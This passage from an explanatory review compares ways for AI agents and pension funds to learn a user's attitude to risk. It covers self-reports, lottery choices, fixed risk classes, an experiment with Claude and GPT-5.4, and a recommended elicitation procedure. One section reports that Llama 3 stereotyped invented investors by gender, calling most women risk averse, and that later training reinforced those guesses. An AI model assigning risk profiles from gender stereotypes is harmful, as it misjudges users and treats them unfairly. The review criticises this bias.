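| Self-report | The user's description goes into its instructions | People may misremember or flatter themselves |
| Preferences between lotteries | It learns a reward function that predicts the user's ratings | Answers shift with the method and the context |

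Clatterbuck and colleagues consider past behaviour the most valid evidence of a user's risk attitudes, because an investing agent with access to the user's trades sees the same kind of decision it will have to make. The agent can still read too much into those trades. For example, a user who bought one fund may never have looked at the alternatives, in which case the purchase doesn't show that they preferred it. Users may also not want an agent to copy their habits, and Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether it should follow what people do or what they say they want.

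They argue against lotteries partly because the estimates change so much with the questions and the context. Another reason is that people choose differently at high stakes when the money is hypothetical, which matters here because an agent's set-up questions would normally pay nothing. Long lists of gambles also tire users, who may give up. Because the data are noisy, a finely tuned model will overfit, so a coarse one should predict better. They also doubt that any fixed theory, including prospect theory, describes one person consistently across situations.

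The evidence on context is their strongest support, since even different paid tasks rank the same people differently. The overfitting argument is weaker. Fitting several parameters to a few answers from one person is a problem, but a developer can avoid most of the damage with shrinkage. Coarse classes do the same thing more crudely.

### Five risk classes

Their alternative starts with the question that AFM rejects, and the developer uses the answer to assign the user to one of five classes. The example behaviour is how early an agent would get its user to the airport for an international flight.

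| Class | Answer | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk aversion | 0–1 | 6 hours |
| Additional risk aversion | 2–3 | 4 hours |
| Default (average aversion) | 4–6 | 3 hours |
| Additional risk love | 7–8 | 2 hours |
| Extreme risk love | 9–10 | 1 hour |

Each class has its own ready-made agent. The developer labels the possible actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, either by expert judgment or with a formula, such as one based on the worst 5% of outcomes. The agent then learns separately in each domain, so if a cautious user keeps booking tight connections, it takes more risk with flights but not with investments. If the user's behaviour is far from their answer, the developer can move them to another class.

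Clatterbuck and colleagues also have a moral reason for preferring a fixed menu. An agent that copied a reckless user could do harm, and its developer would share the blame. They point out that human professionals are not usually expected to match a client's attitude to risk, but follow explicit rules and explain what they are doing.

They did not test the scheme, and they call for more research on it. They base their case on the finding that self-reports are more stable than lottery tasks, but a stable answer can still lead to the wrong action.

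A person's class can also change when they answer the question again, and a user who says 3 one day and 4 the next will spend an hour less at the airport. Suppose answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.4, and two rounds of the question correlate at 0.6, which is about the reliability of such questions. Only about 44% of people will then land in the same class both times, compared with 30% if the two answers were unrelated.

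Using one question for every domain adds a larger error. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Dohmen and colleagues' finding that people's answers for different areas of life correlate at about 0.5. At that correlation, among people who are one standard deviation more cautious than average in general, 28% are bolder than average with money. An agent acting for one of them would start by investing too timidly, and it would have few chances to correct this, because people choose a pension portfolio only once or twice in their lives. Asking about financial risks instead takes no extra effort, and Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend domain-specific questions to developers who insist on using lotteries.

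Going from someone's risk class to a recommended action is the weakest step. How early someone should arrive at the airport depends on the cost of missing the flight as well as their attitude to risk. The table below uses invented chances of missing the flight and assumes that an hour at the airport costs a risk-neutral traveller €20. Its last two columns give the average total cost for a ticket that is cheap to replace and for one that is expensive.

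| Arrival before the flight | Chance of missing it | Missing it costs €300 | Missing it costs €3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | €80 | €620 |
| 2 hours | 5% | €55 | €190 |
| 3 hours | 1% | €63 | €90 |
| 4 hours | 0.2% | €81 | €86 |
| 6 hours | 0% | €120 | €120 |

This traveller should arrive two hours early for the cheap ticket, which the scheme treats as risk-loving, and four hours early for the expensive one, which it treats as risk-averse. An agent that always used the row for the traveller's class would be wrong about at least one ticket, even if it knew the traveller's attitude perfectly. Ranking actions with a formula helps because the agent can recalculate the ranking for each ticket, but somebody still has to decide which position in the ranking to assign to a person who answered 3. AFM's objection to the 0–10 question also applies here.

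### Thirteen choices against a written instruction

Ellis and Huang compared two of these kinds of information. After making their 13 lottery choices, the 267 participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices while writing. Later they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use them to check the agents. The bonus depended on one decision, which could come from the participant's own new choices or from an agent's choices for them, so the instructions could affect the bonus.

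The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, the 13 earlier choices, and another copy the written instructions. The table shows how often each method predicted the later choices.

| Information used | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that the AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
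| All 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected utility with an r fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Random guessing would match 50%. The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small, about 0.4 of a decision in 13. Two choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal Allais-type effects. The agent learned little from easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payoff, because nearly everybody answers them the same way.

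The last row of the table gives some support to lottery measures. A model with a single risk parameter and an error term predicted as well as a large language model, with no significant difference between them. Both beat the 65% that the agent reached with no information about the person, which they could not have done if lottery answers contained only noise.

People's instructions seem to have left out relevant information. They averaged 239 characters, while the AI's own descriptions averaged 1,546 and predicted nearly as well as the choices. The choices worked better for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those for whom the agents differed picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

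Rerunning the analysis with GPT-5.4 gave similar results, except when an agent received both choices and instructions and the two pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two users with identical data could therefore get different decisions because their agents run on different models.

The test was easy for the choice data because the later lotteries were mostly small variations on the earlier ones. Only two questions had much larger stakes, at ten times the original amounts. The results show that choices predict similar choices better than people's own descriptions do. They provide little evidence about an agent that learns from $10 gambles and then invests $100,000 or books a flight. Ellis and Huang also did not test the 0–10 question, so they have not shown that Clatterbuck and colleagues' classes would do worse.

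### Guessing the profile from a description

An agent could also skip the questions and infer a risk profile from who the user is. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested this on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using 400 invented people described by another AI model. When asked to classify each person as an investor, Llama called 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse. When dividing $10 between a share fund and government bonds, it put an average of $6.33 into shares for men and $5.11 for women.

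The differences disappeared on prospect-theory questions. Llama's estimated loss aversion was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women, which would mean that both weigh losses less than gains. Liu and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of statements, one that fitted the person's risk class and one that did not, and report that this improved the models' answers on the complex tasks.

The risk classes in that training came from the model's own guesses in the first test, not from real people's choices. The training therefore made the models more consistent with their assumptions about gender and age without making those assumptions more accurate. Newer models would guess better, but labels made this way would cause the same problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept group averages only as a starting point and warn that relying on them can amount to stereotyping. A better use of the averages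 is to shrink the user's own estimate towards them.

### A procedure for funds and agents

The questions should resemble the decision. A pension fund can ask about total monthly incomes, and a travel agent about journey times. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a choice between a flight that has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, and one that has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so the choice depends only on the user's attitude to the spread. About ten such choices, most of them difficult, plus one 0–10 question about the same domain would be a reasonable start. One choice should appear twice, and one should include an option that is worse in every respect, to show how carefully the person answers. An agent can then write a description of the user's preferences from these choices and let the user correct it,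 since people seem to find it hard to write one unaided.

The fund or developer should store every answer with its amounts, probabilities, wording and date, because a later analyst may want to fit a different error model. They should record the estimate as a range and name its domain, so that nobody applies a figure for flights to a pension. AFM found the records of several funds incomplete. In one case, a different adviser had converted the survey into policy, and the survey report did not show which conclusions the fund had accepted. An agent's developer should also record a rule for conflicts between the user's instructions and their past choices, or the outcome will depend on the underlying model.

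Dutch law allows at most five years between surveys. AFM suggests asking again sooner after a large change in membership or an external shock, but only once short-lived emotions have passed. There is little evidence that shocks change people's answers. *P(l)ay-As-You-Go*, a study that repeated the bomb task and the 0–10 question in the field, found no measurable effect from COVID-19 or from the jump in fuel prices after the invasion of Ukraine. People's answers became more consistent over the early rounds, and the correlations settled at about 0.48 for the task and 0.65 for the question. A second survey soon after the first may therefore be more useful than one after each crisis.

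An agent can watch for signs that its estimate has gone wrong. If it normally predicts 74% of a user's decisions correctly, it will get 10 or fewer right out of 20 only about 2% of the time, so a run that bad is a good reason to ask the user again. So is any decision in a new domain or at much larger stakes than before.

The fund or agent can decide whether to use the estimate by working out the best action at both ends of its range. A member whose r lies between 4.5 and 6 should hold 17% to 22% in shares, so a portfolio with 20% suits them either way. If the range is 2 to 6, the best share runs from 17% to 50%, and the fund should ask more questions or use a default, such as the portfolio for the average member of the same age. If the fund or agent has asked no questions in a domain, the default is safer than an estimate from another domain. Ellis and Huang's agent matched 65% of choices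 with no personal information, so a sensible default can be right fairly often.

Some uncertainty should make the default more cautious. Suppose a member's true r is 5. Under Merton's assumptions, a fund that estimates it at 2.5 puts 40% into shares instead of 20%, which leaves the member as badly off as losing 0.4% of their wealth each year. A fund that estimates it at 10 puts 10% into shares, which is equivalent to losing 0.1% a year. Whatever the true r, using half of it causes four times the loss of using double.

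Too much caution can also harm people. *Individual pension risk preference elicitation*, a study of members of five pension plans, found large welfare losses because the plans invested more safely than their members' answers implied. The estimate of those losses depends on the survey answers being right, and Goossens and colleagues' results show how much such answers can change with the method. A fund can therefore use a moderately cautious default and let members ask for more risk, and an agent should ask for confirmation before any large decision that its user cannot undo.
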